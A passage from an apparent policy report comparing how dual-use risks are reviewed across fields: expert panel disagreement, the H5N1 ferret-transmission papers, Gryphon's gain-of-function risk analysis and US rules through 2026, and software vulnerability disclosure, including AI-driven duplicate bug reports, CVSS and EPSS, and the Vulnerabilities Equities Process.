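US policy requires a panel of at least five people to review dual-use research at an institution. Greene and colleagues use their results to estimate how often such a panel would contain nobody who wanted to stop a project. Two of the eight experts who answered would have stopped the insect project. If a quarter of all experts would stop it, the chance that five randomly chosen reviewers include none of them is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or about 24%. Only one expert in eight would have stopped the psilocybin project, so the chance for that project is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or about 51%.

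A panel like this may never hear the argument for stopping. Discussion can make this worse, because people who already agree tend to become more certain when they talk. Greene and colleagues note that this fits anecdotal reports of panels that approve nearly everything.

The percentages are very rough because they come from eight people's answers. If two in eight would stop a project, the true share of experts who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The chance that a panel has no such expert could therefore range from below 1% to 85%.

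The voting rule also affects how consistent panels are. Suppose a quarter of experts would stop the insect project, and each panel member votes independently, without discussion. The table shows what would happen if two institutions each convened a panel of five.

| Rule | Chance that a panel stops the project | Chance that the two panels decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must want to stop it | 10% | 19% |
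| One objection is enough | 76% | 36% |

Both institutions could use the same form and still reach opposite decisions because they count the votes differently. A form that leaves out the voting rule therefore omits one of the biggest influences on the result. A majority rule is more consistent here, but if the project should be stopped, both panels would usually fail to stop it.

### How far the results apply

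The study probably overstates how much real review panels disagree. Its participants worked alone, whereas panel members can share what they know. The participants also could not ask the project team questions, and several wrote that they lacked the information to judge.

Greene and colleagues also chose projects that had raised some concern, while the competition's rules exclude the most dangerous work. Most of the cases were therefore borderline, and people tend to agree more about clear ones. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 55% of reviewers gave a sound proposal the same overall score, but for proposals with a serious weakness, no more than 39% gave the most common score. An institution would see less disagreement across all its projects than Greene and colleagues found, but it needs a review process mainly for the borderline ones.

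The study may understate the disagreement. Participants chose from four answers for each strategy, ranging from "not necessary" to a condition for continuing, but Greene and colleagues combined these into two. An expert who wanted the team to "seriously consider" a measure therefore counted as agreeing with one who would have required it.

Nobody knows the correct rating for any of the four projects. The study can show that some of the experts must be wrong, since a project cannot be both very risky and barely risky, but it cannot show which ones, or whether experts are more accurate than students. On average, the experts rated the projects 0.6 points less risky than the students did, perhaps because experts have seen promising ideas fail more often.

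### Reducing the disagreement

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The students rated the psilocybin project's risk at 3.5 on average, while the experts rated it at 1.8. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as dual-use research. One sentence in the instructions could settle that. Instructions for assessing an AI finding would similarly need to specify whether "harm" includes fraud or only deaths.

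Other disagreements are about facts. Greene and colleagues propose giving reviewers background information, such as how often similar projects succeed and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse them. Along with a score, reviewers would describe the harm they fear and how it would happen. Two reviewers who both rate a finding 4 may be worried about different attacks, and a redaction that prevents one may not prevent the other.

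Members should also form a view privately before the discussion starts, as in the IDEA protocol. Greene and colleagues would then have each member share that view in full, which ensures that a lone objector speaks.

Reviewers who agree on all the facts may still accept different amounts of risk. Greene and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which assumes a very low level of risk that almost everyone would accept and requires the safeguards needed to reach it. A shared threshold would remove one source of inconsistency. But regulators can model a reactor accident much better than they can model what strangers will do with a published method, so reviewers might agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether a finding exceeds it.

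Reviewers can agree on a safeguard that imposes little burden without agreeing about the size of the risk. More than 80% of the participants recommended stronger security for the psilocybin project, although their risk ratings for it differed widely. Greene and colleagues suggest turning such agreements into default rules, which would leave panels more time for the cases they disagree about. An AI developer could do the same by reporting every software flaw privately to the vendor first, and convening a panel only when there is no vendor to tell or someone proposes to publish before a fix is ready.

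## Has formal risk-benefit analysis improved decisions in biosecurity?

Biosecurity offers a rare test of formal risk-benefit analysis, because the US government commissioned an analysis of about a thousand pages before deciding which virus research to fund. The analysis helped officials decide which experiments to review. It did not establish whether the benefits of those experiments outweighed the risks, and there is no good evidence that it prevented any harm.

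### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 two research groups submitted papers showing that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin to *Nature*. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but about 60% of the 602 people known to have caught it had died, as Tu notes in *Between Publishing and Perishing*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not know that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers.

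US officials asked the NSABB to review the papers and recommend what to do with them. The board could only advise, because the government had no power over the journals. After its first review, in October 2011, the board concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods, and urged the government to create a secure way to share the methods with scientists who needed them.

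No system existed for sharing the methods only with vetted scientists, and designing one proved hard. An international agreement links access to flu virus samples with a share in the benefits of the research, so some countries might have stopped sending samples if scientists kept the results from them. A World Health Organization panel discussed these problems in February 2012 and recommended full publication. Tu adds that hundreds of scientists would have qualified to see the methods, and that many outside the two laboratories already knew them. Vetting might not have stopped a malicious insider. The FBI identified the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters as Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades researching anthrax in government laboratories.

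NIH then asked both groups for revised papers, and the board met again in late March 2012. Its members read the revisions, considered new unpublished data about the disease, and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. The majority thought the data posed no immediate threat and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board did not say how much weight it gave each reason.

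*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's methods as controlled knowledge and warned him that he could go to prison for up to six years if he published them without an export licence. He obtained the licence, and *Science* published his paper.

There is no sign that the board used a formal method for either recommendation. The Congressional Research Service points out that no accepted method existed for estimating the probabilities, so analysts could reach different and equally valid conclusions. *Nature* did commission an independent assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then decided not to consider redacting key details from any future paper.

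A formal comparison could have helped even without precise probabilities. The first step in Douglas's procedure is to list the outcomes of each option, which would have raised the question of whether anyone could run a restricted-access system. If nobody could, the choice was between publishing the methods and keeping them from everyone, which the board's first recommendation did not address.

Waiting had some value because the new information changed the board's advice. But one member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper alleged that NIH had selected speakers and briefings that favoured publication. NIH answered in a letter. If the member was right, the new evidence was weaker than it seemed, because a one-sided briefing would have supported publication whether or not it was safe.

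### From publication to funding

The argument then moved to whether the government should pay for such experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how this happened. In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported a series of safety lapses, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactive. Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group demanded a quantitative risk assessment before anyone created more potential pandemic viruses. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that research is too unpredictable for anyone to assess its risks and benefits accurately.

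That October the government paused funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It also ordered a review, for which the contractor Gryphon Scientific analysed the risks and benefits.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already argued that even a moderate programme of such experiments would put many lives at risk, and that scientists should not run it if safer work could provide the same benefits. Selgelid explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors wanted risk-benefit analysts to count only the benefits that a dangerous experiment adds to those of a safer one.

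### What Gryphon found

Gryphon's eight-month study concerned funding, so it did not assess whether a journal should publish any particular paper. The study had three parts, each using a different approach. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

| Part | Approach | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Quantitative models of infections, outbreaks and pandemics | Few accidents would start an outbreak, but a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of patients would be riskier than any known natural strain |
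| Misuse | Partly quantitative study of past incidents, security measures and published methods | Theft and sabotage deserve as much attention as accidents |
| Benefits | Literature review and interviews | Some work on vaccines and treatments depends on these experiments, while other work has alternatives |

Theft matters so much because laboratories monitor their workers and can isolate them, whereas a thief could infect the public in secret. Gryphon estimated that one such infection every 50 to 200 years would be as dangerous as all the accidents combined.

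The study of published methods most closely resembles a decision about whether to release a finding. Gryphon counted a result as a remaining risk only if it could help an attacker and nobody had yet published a way to achieve it. By this test, further influenza research posed little information risk because the methods were already published.

This test is a reasonable way to estimate the marginal harm of the next paper, but every publication makes the following one look safer. The test also cannot show whether the NSABB gave the right advice in 2012, since so little risk remained partly because papers like those two were published in full. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the board that new experiments would bring new information risks.

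Gryphon did not quantify the benefits. Its staff contacted everyone who had made an argument in the published debate and tried to check each claim. Inglesby objected that the conclusions mainly reflected the opinions of people who supported the research. Minutes of the meeting (NSABB, 2016) give this criticism some support, because Gryphon's staff said they had received little response from scientists who used only the safer methods.

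The board's working group called the analysis thorough and rigorous but found that it did not present risks and benefits in comparable terms. This made it impossible to subtract expected deaths from expected lives saved, as Douglas's procedure requires.

### Sixteen deaths a year, or none, or thousands

Even the accident estimates left room for enormous disagreement. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's figures to estimate how many deaths to expect from one laboratory's work for one year on a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between mammals. His calculation has four steps:

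1. Gryphon knew of no infections among workers in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but assumed for its estimate that three had gone unnoticed. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% a year for each laboratory.
2. Precautions like those in SARS laboratories cut this to about 3% of its value, or 0.0045% a year.
3. An infection has a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak, which then has a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic. Together these make 0.4%.
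4. A pandemic that infected a quarter of the world's 7.3 billion people and killed 5% of them would cause about 91 million deaths.

Multiplying 0.000045 × 0.004 × 91 million gives about 16 expected deaths a year. Klotz says no ethics board would approve a study with that expected toll.

Gryphon had described the risk of a pandemic by its "return period", the average time between events. On Klotz's figures, one laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 5.6 million years. The same risk sounds very small when expressed this way, because the return period leaves out how many people would die.

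Return periods can mislead even their critics. Klotz gives a return period of 55,600 years for ten laboratories working for ten years, but the 1-in-55,600 chance he calculated covers the whole ten-year programme. If the ten laboratories kept working, the average wait would be about 556,000 years.

The choice of assumptions matters even more than the units. The table changes Klotz's inputs within the range that he or Gryphon discussed.

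| Change to the calculation | Expected deaths per laboratory per year |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| No unnoticed infections | 0 |
| Ten unnoticed infections | 55 |
| 60% of patients die, as in confirmed H5N1 cases | 197 |
| An infected worker has a 20% chance of starting a pandemic | 820 |
| The last two changes together | 9,900 |

Klotz calls the three unnoticed infections an educated guess, but the figure is less arbitrary than that suggests, because three per 2,000 is also the usual 95% upper limit on a rate after 2,000 laboratory-years without a case. That limit assumes the records are complete, which Klotz doubts. A worker with mild flu may never notice it, or may assume they caught it elsewhere.

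He also thinks Gryphon did not need the separate step for a local outbreak, since one infected worker could start a pandemic directly. Removing that step multiplies the estimated risk by 50. But the step accounts for the monitoring and isolation of laboratory workers, so removing it may exaggerate the danger.

Fouchier argued that the true risk was lower than Gryphon's estimates. He told the NSABB that any absolute figure was hypothetical, because nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses. He added that Gryphon had ignored extra precautions like those in his own laboratory, which in his view reduced the risk from low to very low. If such precautions prevented 99% of infections, Klotz's figure of 16 deaths would fall to 0.16.

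People on both sides also objected to Gryphon's standard of comparison. Gryphon often compared modified flu viruses with the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, one of the deadliest in history. Many experiments look tolerable by that standard, and Inglesby rejected it as a threshold for acceptable risk. Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech pointed out that the risk is infinitely higher than in a laboratory that does no such work, but every experiment looks bad by that standard. For a funder, the most useful comparison is with safer research that the same money could fund.

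Klotz complained that the accident chapter did not give sources for much of its data, but he could still identify the assumptions that mattered because Gryphon had written them down. Critics had much less to check in the NSABB's 2012 reasons.

### What the analysis changed

Gryphon's clearest influence was on which research the NSABB wanted the government to review. Earlier rules applied to named viruses. In May 2016 the board recommended extra review for research likely to produce any pathogen that is both highly contagious and highly deadly in people, whatever pathogen the researchers start with. Gryphon had found that this combination could create more risk than any other. The working group had Gryphon's analysis when it drafted its advice, but the match between the two does not prove that the analysis caused the change. Epstein, who attended the January meeting for the Department of Homeland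 Security, calls the new definition a significant advance.

Gryphon had less influence on how reviewers should decide. One of the board's eight conditions for funding was that the potential benefits justify the potential risks, but the board did not provide a scale for comparing them. Epstein warns that reviewers could use vague gains in knowledge to justify any amount of risk.

He considers the condition that the pathogen could also arise naturally another important safeguard. Without it, scientists might build a virus that threatens people only because they built it. The board took this condition from a 2013 framework for H5N1 research, after leaving it out of a January draft that already drew on Gryphon's analysis.

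### Putting a price on the risk

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes including the price of each project's risk to the public in its budget. Funding panels could then compare projects as they already do when benefits are uncertain, without a separate estimate of the benefits. Such estimates are difficult because researchers often cannot list what a new project might discover, whereas analysts can list the steps by which an accident might cause a pandemic.

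For example, suppose a project costs $1 million a year and the government values a life at $10 million. If the project causes an average of 16 deaths a year, its full annual cost is $161 million, and a panel should fund it only if it is worth more than 161 ordinary projects of the same size. The extra charge would be zero if there were no unnoticed infections, and $99 billion under the most pessimistic assumptions in the table above. The proposal doesn't need the missing estimate of benefits, but the charge is only as accurate as the estimate of risk.

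Insurers could price the risk of laboratory accidents if a law made laboratories liable even when nobody was negligent and required them to buy cover. Insurers would lose money if they charged too little, so they would have a reason to investigate the risk carefully. Farquhar and colleagues note that insurers already sell cover for terrorism and cyberattacks.

People who did not cause an outbreak often pay for the damage. After poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors could not show that any particular party was negligent. They therefore could not seek damages, and governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost.

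Insurance works less well for the worst outcomes. No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law would probably need to cap liability, and a cap weakens the incentive to prevent losses above it. Laboratories might also stop reporting accidents if each one raised their premiums, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases.

Liability would be especially hard to apply to a published finding, because an attacker might combine several papers years later and a court might be unable to establish which one had made the attack possible. The other version of the proposal, a charge that a public body sets in advance, does not require proof of liability, so it could cover misuse as well as accidents. But someone would still have to estimate the probability of an attack.

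### US rules since 2017

The White House adopted most of the NSABB's advice in January 2017, and the health department ended its funding pause that December and issued its own rules. The board had wanted researchers to share their results broadly, but the new guidance asked them to communicate the results responsibly, which leaves room to withhold details.

The health department reviewed only four proposals over the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of another, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogen the rules covered. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless this explains the gap, as Epstein points out, the department was not reviewing most of the research the rules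 were meant to cover.

In May 2024 the government combined these rules with its policy on other dual-use research. The new policy still required the benefits to justify the risks, but it omitted the safeguard against building a pathogen that would be unlikely to cause a pandemic unless someone made it.

President Trump then moved from case-by-case review towards prohibition. His executive order of May 2025 led agencies to suspend some projects, and a new policy replaced the 2024 rules in July 2026. It bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, defined by seven outcomes that include making an agent more transmissible and reconstructing an extinct one, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says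 that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance".

A ban is easier to apply consistently than a risk-benefit analysis, and researchers cannot avoid it by promising vague benefits. But it also stops any project in the category that would have done more good than harm. For instance, the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus later suggested that their work had helped health officials manage the 2009 flu pandemic, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. A similar project could not receive federal money now.

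The wording of a ban also matters a great deal. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter control, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects will stay suspended under the new policy.

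CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban. The policy applies only to federally supported research, but officials will consider rules for private work.

Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor biological research that uses AI. The policy does not bar funding for this research, and its funding ban does not stop an AI company from producing a hazardous biological finding with its own money.

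### Evidence on outcomes

No study appears to have shown that any of these reviews reduced accidents or attacks. A decade without a pandemic would be very weak evidence that they did, because the estimated chance of laboratories causing one in that time is so small. Klotz's main estimate is that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 0.0018% chance of causing a pandemic, and his higher estimate is 0.09%.

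The decision to publish the H5N1 papers in full is just as hard to judge, because nobody can observe how well health officials would have tracked the virus with only the redacted versions.

It is clearer that reviews change what happens to research. None of the four proposals that the health department reviewed went ahead as submitted. In 2012 NIH checked 785 projects involving listed pathogens and toxins, identified ten as dual-use research of concern, and agreed on precautions with the researchers. These changes came from expert review rather than a calculation of expected value, and nobody has measured how much harm they prevented or how much useful work they delayed.

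Journals seem to have changed less. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals in which none reported rejecting a paper on biosecurity grounds.

Better evidence would require more disclosure about federal reviews of this research. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews before the research begins. If those reviews included forecasts of laboratory accidents and of specific benefits, such as a vaccine trial within five years, outsiders could later check how accurate the forecasts were.

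## What is the record in software security, health and conservation?

People who find software flaws make thousands of similar release decisions every year, and outsiders can count many of the results. Researchers have measured how often two people find the same flaw, how quickly vendors fix flaws, and which flaws attackers go on to use. Forecasts built on attack data are now far better than expert ratings at identifying the flaws that attackers will use. There is much less evidence on whether formal tools help people decide if a flaw should be disclosed at all. In health and conservation, analysts have published many value-of-information calculations, but it is hard to find decisions that changed because of them.

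### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 measured how often other people rediscover a flaw, and got very different answers.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits from a private research group they call BUSBY. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and these flaws had no public fix. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years of records.

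Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 software flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had been reported to the vendor by more than one person.

| Flaws studied | Found again within 90 days | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Chrome browser | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android phones | 20.2% | 21.9% |

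The studies looked at different flaws and different finders. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could use to break into systems, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report flaws to vendors. The stockpile study also counted a flaw only after it became public, so its figures would not include a spy agency that found the same flaw and used it quietly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly argues that the critics' main concern is not quite how often flaws become public.

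Ablon and Bogart's other results imply a higher rate for new flaws. They estimate that a quarter of exploits become public within 1.51 years, which is about 17% a year. Their average life of 6.9 years implies 13.5% a year if the rate is constant. The 5.76% figure is probably lower because it describes a whole stockpile, including old flaws that had already stayed secret for years. It therefore probably understates the chance that a newly found flaw will be rediscovered within a year.

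The rediscovery rates from vendors' records are uncertain too. People have little reason to report a flaw after a patch comes out, so the records miss later discoveries. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. Herr and colleagues, by contrast, first published rates that were too high, partly because they had counted duplicates from Google's automatic testing system. They also removed an estimate that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might explain up to a third of the zero-day flaws detected in use each year.

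### AI and duplicate discoveries

No study appears to have repeated these measurements since AI models began finding flaws in large numbers, but people who receive the reports describe a sharp change. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as saying that reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most are now correct. Every day the team also sees two people report the same bug, which he says never happened before.

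Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws before the agreed publication date. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) said duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

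Bagnall's figure of a third is about three times the old rate for Chrome, but the comparison is rough. Bagnall gave an impression rather than a count, and the figure may include minor bugs, which people tend to rediscover more often. The bug-reporting company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier. Tarreau's account is better evidence that AI is the cause, because it compares the same mailing list before and after.

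One reason for the change is that people are running the same tools on the same code, so their discoveries are no longer independent. More people are also looking. Public records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, according to *SoK*, up from 3,987 a year earlier.

New Linux kernel documentation changes the project's disclosure rules by requiring people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

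This makes sense for a project that can merge a fix within days, but it would be risky for a slower one. Most of the known second finders are honest people who reported what they found. If a third of 1,000 secret flaws have a second finder, and one in ten of those finders is an attacker, attackers know about 33 of the flaws. Publishing all 1,000 before the fixes are ready would tell attackers about every one. More frequent rediscovery is therefore a stronger argument for shortening secrecy than for abolishing it. Bagnall adds that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

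In October 2026, a plan by companies to keep two critical flaws in PHP secret until patches were ready broke down. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at Calif discovered the flaws in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models. Three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out.

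A longer delay came before the AI discovery. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the flaws back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, partly because every option might break other software. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server. Studying whether that was possible would have had a high value of information, because a positive answer would probably have ended the delay.

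### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a vulnerability made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study measured the effect of actual disclosure, while a disclosure deadline works mostly through the threat of it.

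The evidence on deadlines themselves is weaker. Google's Project Zero, which has a 90-day deadline, said in 2022 that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the bugs it reported, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Other things may have changed over those years, and Google had no comparison group without a deadline.

The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, allows them 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This is consistent with the prediction, from the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, that vendors work to the deadline. But vendors might have needed about four months anyway, and the figures leave out flaws they never fixed.

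A deadline also cannot give a volunteer maintainer more time. The share of reports that lead to a fix varies enormously between programmes:

| Source of the reports | Number reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The programmes examined different software, and the flaws varied in age and severity, so the table does not show that sending fewer reports would get more of them fixed. It does suggest that a disclosure date is not enough to get flaws fixed when thousands of reports arrive together. This problem did not begin with AI. Within 90 days, maintainers fixed only 26% of the kernel bugs that an automatic tester called syzbot reported between 2019 and 2023.

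Software flaws found by AI can be fixed quickly. In 2026 Chrome took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws when the report named an AI system as the finder, less than for outsiders' reports in general. *SoK* also found that three vendors who ran AI tools on their own code shipped many times more fixes than before.

Installing the fix takes time too. Large organisations can take more than six months to patch a program on 90% of their machines. In one study, automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Someone choosing a deadline needs these figures as well as the time the vendor takes to produce the fix.

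### Rating severity and predicting attacks

Most organisations have more software flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank them. They usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. A reviewer answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage an attack could do. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high severity, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical.

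Reviewers often disagree even though the questions are fixed. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. When 59 users took a follow-up survey about the same flaws, 68% gave different severity ratings from before. So part of the disagreement comes from individual reviewers changing their minds, and adding more experts to a panel would not prevent that.

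High CVSS scores are also a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that they had not, a method used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. Fixing flaws because they had high CVSS scores was no better than picking them at random. The presence of an exploit on the black market was a much better sign of danger.

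The scoring system is not entirely at fault for this, since it was built to rate severity rather than likelihood. But even as a severity label, it excludes fewer flaws than it used to, with critical and high ratings rising from 46% of scored flaws in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026.

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model trained on records of real attacks. Every day it estimates the probability that attackers will use each publicly listed flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two systems on data from October 2023, when it observed attacks on 3,852 of 139,473 listed flaws.

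| Rule for choosing what to fix | Flaws to fix | Of these, attacked | Share of all attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% |

An organisation using the EPSS rule would have covered about three-quarters as many attacked flaws as one using the CVSS rule, with less than 5% of the work. It would still have missed more than a third of all attacked flaws, which a hospital might find unacceptable. The comparison comes from EPSS's own publisher and counts a flaw as safe if nobody detected an attack, but the difference is far too large to be ordinary measurement error.

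The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps defenders decide which flaws to fix, but it is little help in deciding whether to disclose one. It covers only flaws that are already public, and some of its best predictors, such as published exploit code, appear after disclosure. A model for release decisions would need records of flaws that people kept secret and what happened to them.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose

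The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether an agency that knows about an undisclosed software flaw should tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, policing or military operations. The government has records of these decisions but keeps most of them secret.

The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency submits a flaw, other agencies say whether they have an interest in it, and a board of their representatives tries to reach a consensus. If it cannot, the members vote. Under the charter, members consider how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw, how much harm an attack could do, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

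These are most of the inputs to an expected-value calculation, but the charter does not say how to weigh them. Ablon and Bogart explain how the same low rate of rediscovery can support either choice. The government has a reason to keep a flaw secret if flaws are plentiful, because attackers will find another once this one is fixed, and also if flaws are scarce and hard to find, because an adversary probably will not find this one. But if an attack would be severe enough, even a small chance of rediscovery is a reason to disclose the flaw.

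AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret if widely available models can find it, because an adversary can run the same models. It may weaken the case less for flaws that take unusual skill to exploit. Herr and colleagues caution that no public research shows how the flaws the government holds differ from ordinary ones, so neither 2017 study can supply the right rediscovery rate.

Secrets can also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and criminals used one of the flaws those tools exploited to spread the WannaCry worm. Herr and colleagues examined five serious flaws in the leak and found that only one had already been discovered and patched. An estimate based on rediscovery alone would not have accounted for attackers learning about the other four through the leak.

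Outsiders cannot tell whether the board makes good decisions. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in an earlier year. It did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed. The NSA claimed in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The board could publish more without identifying any flaw, for example by reporting how often others later discovered the ones it had kept.

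### Value of information in health and conservation

A health funder should pay for a trial if the result could change treatment enough to justify the cost, and a value-of-information analysis estimates whether it could. *A Systematic and Critical Review of the Evolving Methods and Applications of Value of Information in Academia and Practice* (Steuten, van de Wetering and colleagues, 2013) found 118 papers on such analyses in medicine up to the end of 2011, half of them about methods. Real applications of the most useful version, which estimates the value of a specific proposed study, remained scarce.

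Claxton and Sculpher (2006), in *Using Value of Information Analysis to Prioritise Health Research*, describe pilots of the method for two British bodies, the health service's technology assessment programme and NICE, which advises on treatments. The pilots showed that analysts could apply the method to real research priorities, but not that patients did better as a result, because nobody knows what the unfunded trials would have found.

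The record in conservation is similar. Bolam, Grainger and colleagues (2019), in *Using the Value of Information to Improve Conservation Decision Making*, searched 1,225 papers for applications of the method to biodiversity. They found that its use was increasing, but could not tell whether or how the papers had informed management or policy.

One of the better-known applications concerns whooping cranes, which conservationists were reintroducing to eastern North America. The flock had raised almost no chicks by 2009, and there were dozens of possible explanations. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which Uncertainty?*, asked a panel of experts how likely each explanation was and how the birds would respond to different strategies. They then calculated which uncertainties were most worth resolving. The paper provided a basis for designing a management programme, but it does not report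 whether the cranes did better as a result.

Duck hunting regulation is a clearer case of formal learning that affects real decisions. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set annual hunting rules using several competing models of how mallard populations respond. Surveys of the birds show which model predicted best, and the Service gives that model more weight the following year. It is hard to say how much this procedure has helped, because there is no second mallard population under the old rules to compare with.

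### Which of these conditions AI findings meet

Exploit prediction and duck management share several advantages. The same kind of decision recurs, and the results arrive within a year. Someone collects those results in a form that can prove a forecast wrong, and the forecasters use them to improve the next ones. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process also involves repeated decisions, but outsiders cannot see the results. Health funders can count patients' outcomes but may wait years for them.

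AI findings meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Finding | Do similar decisions recur? | How soon do results arrive? | What can people count? |
|---|---|---|---|
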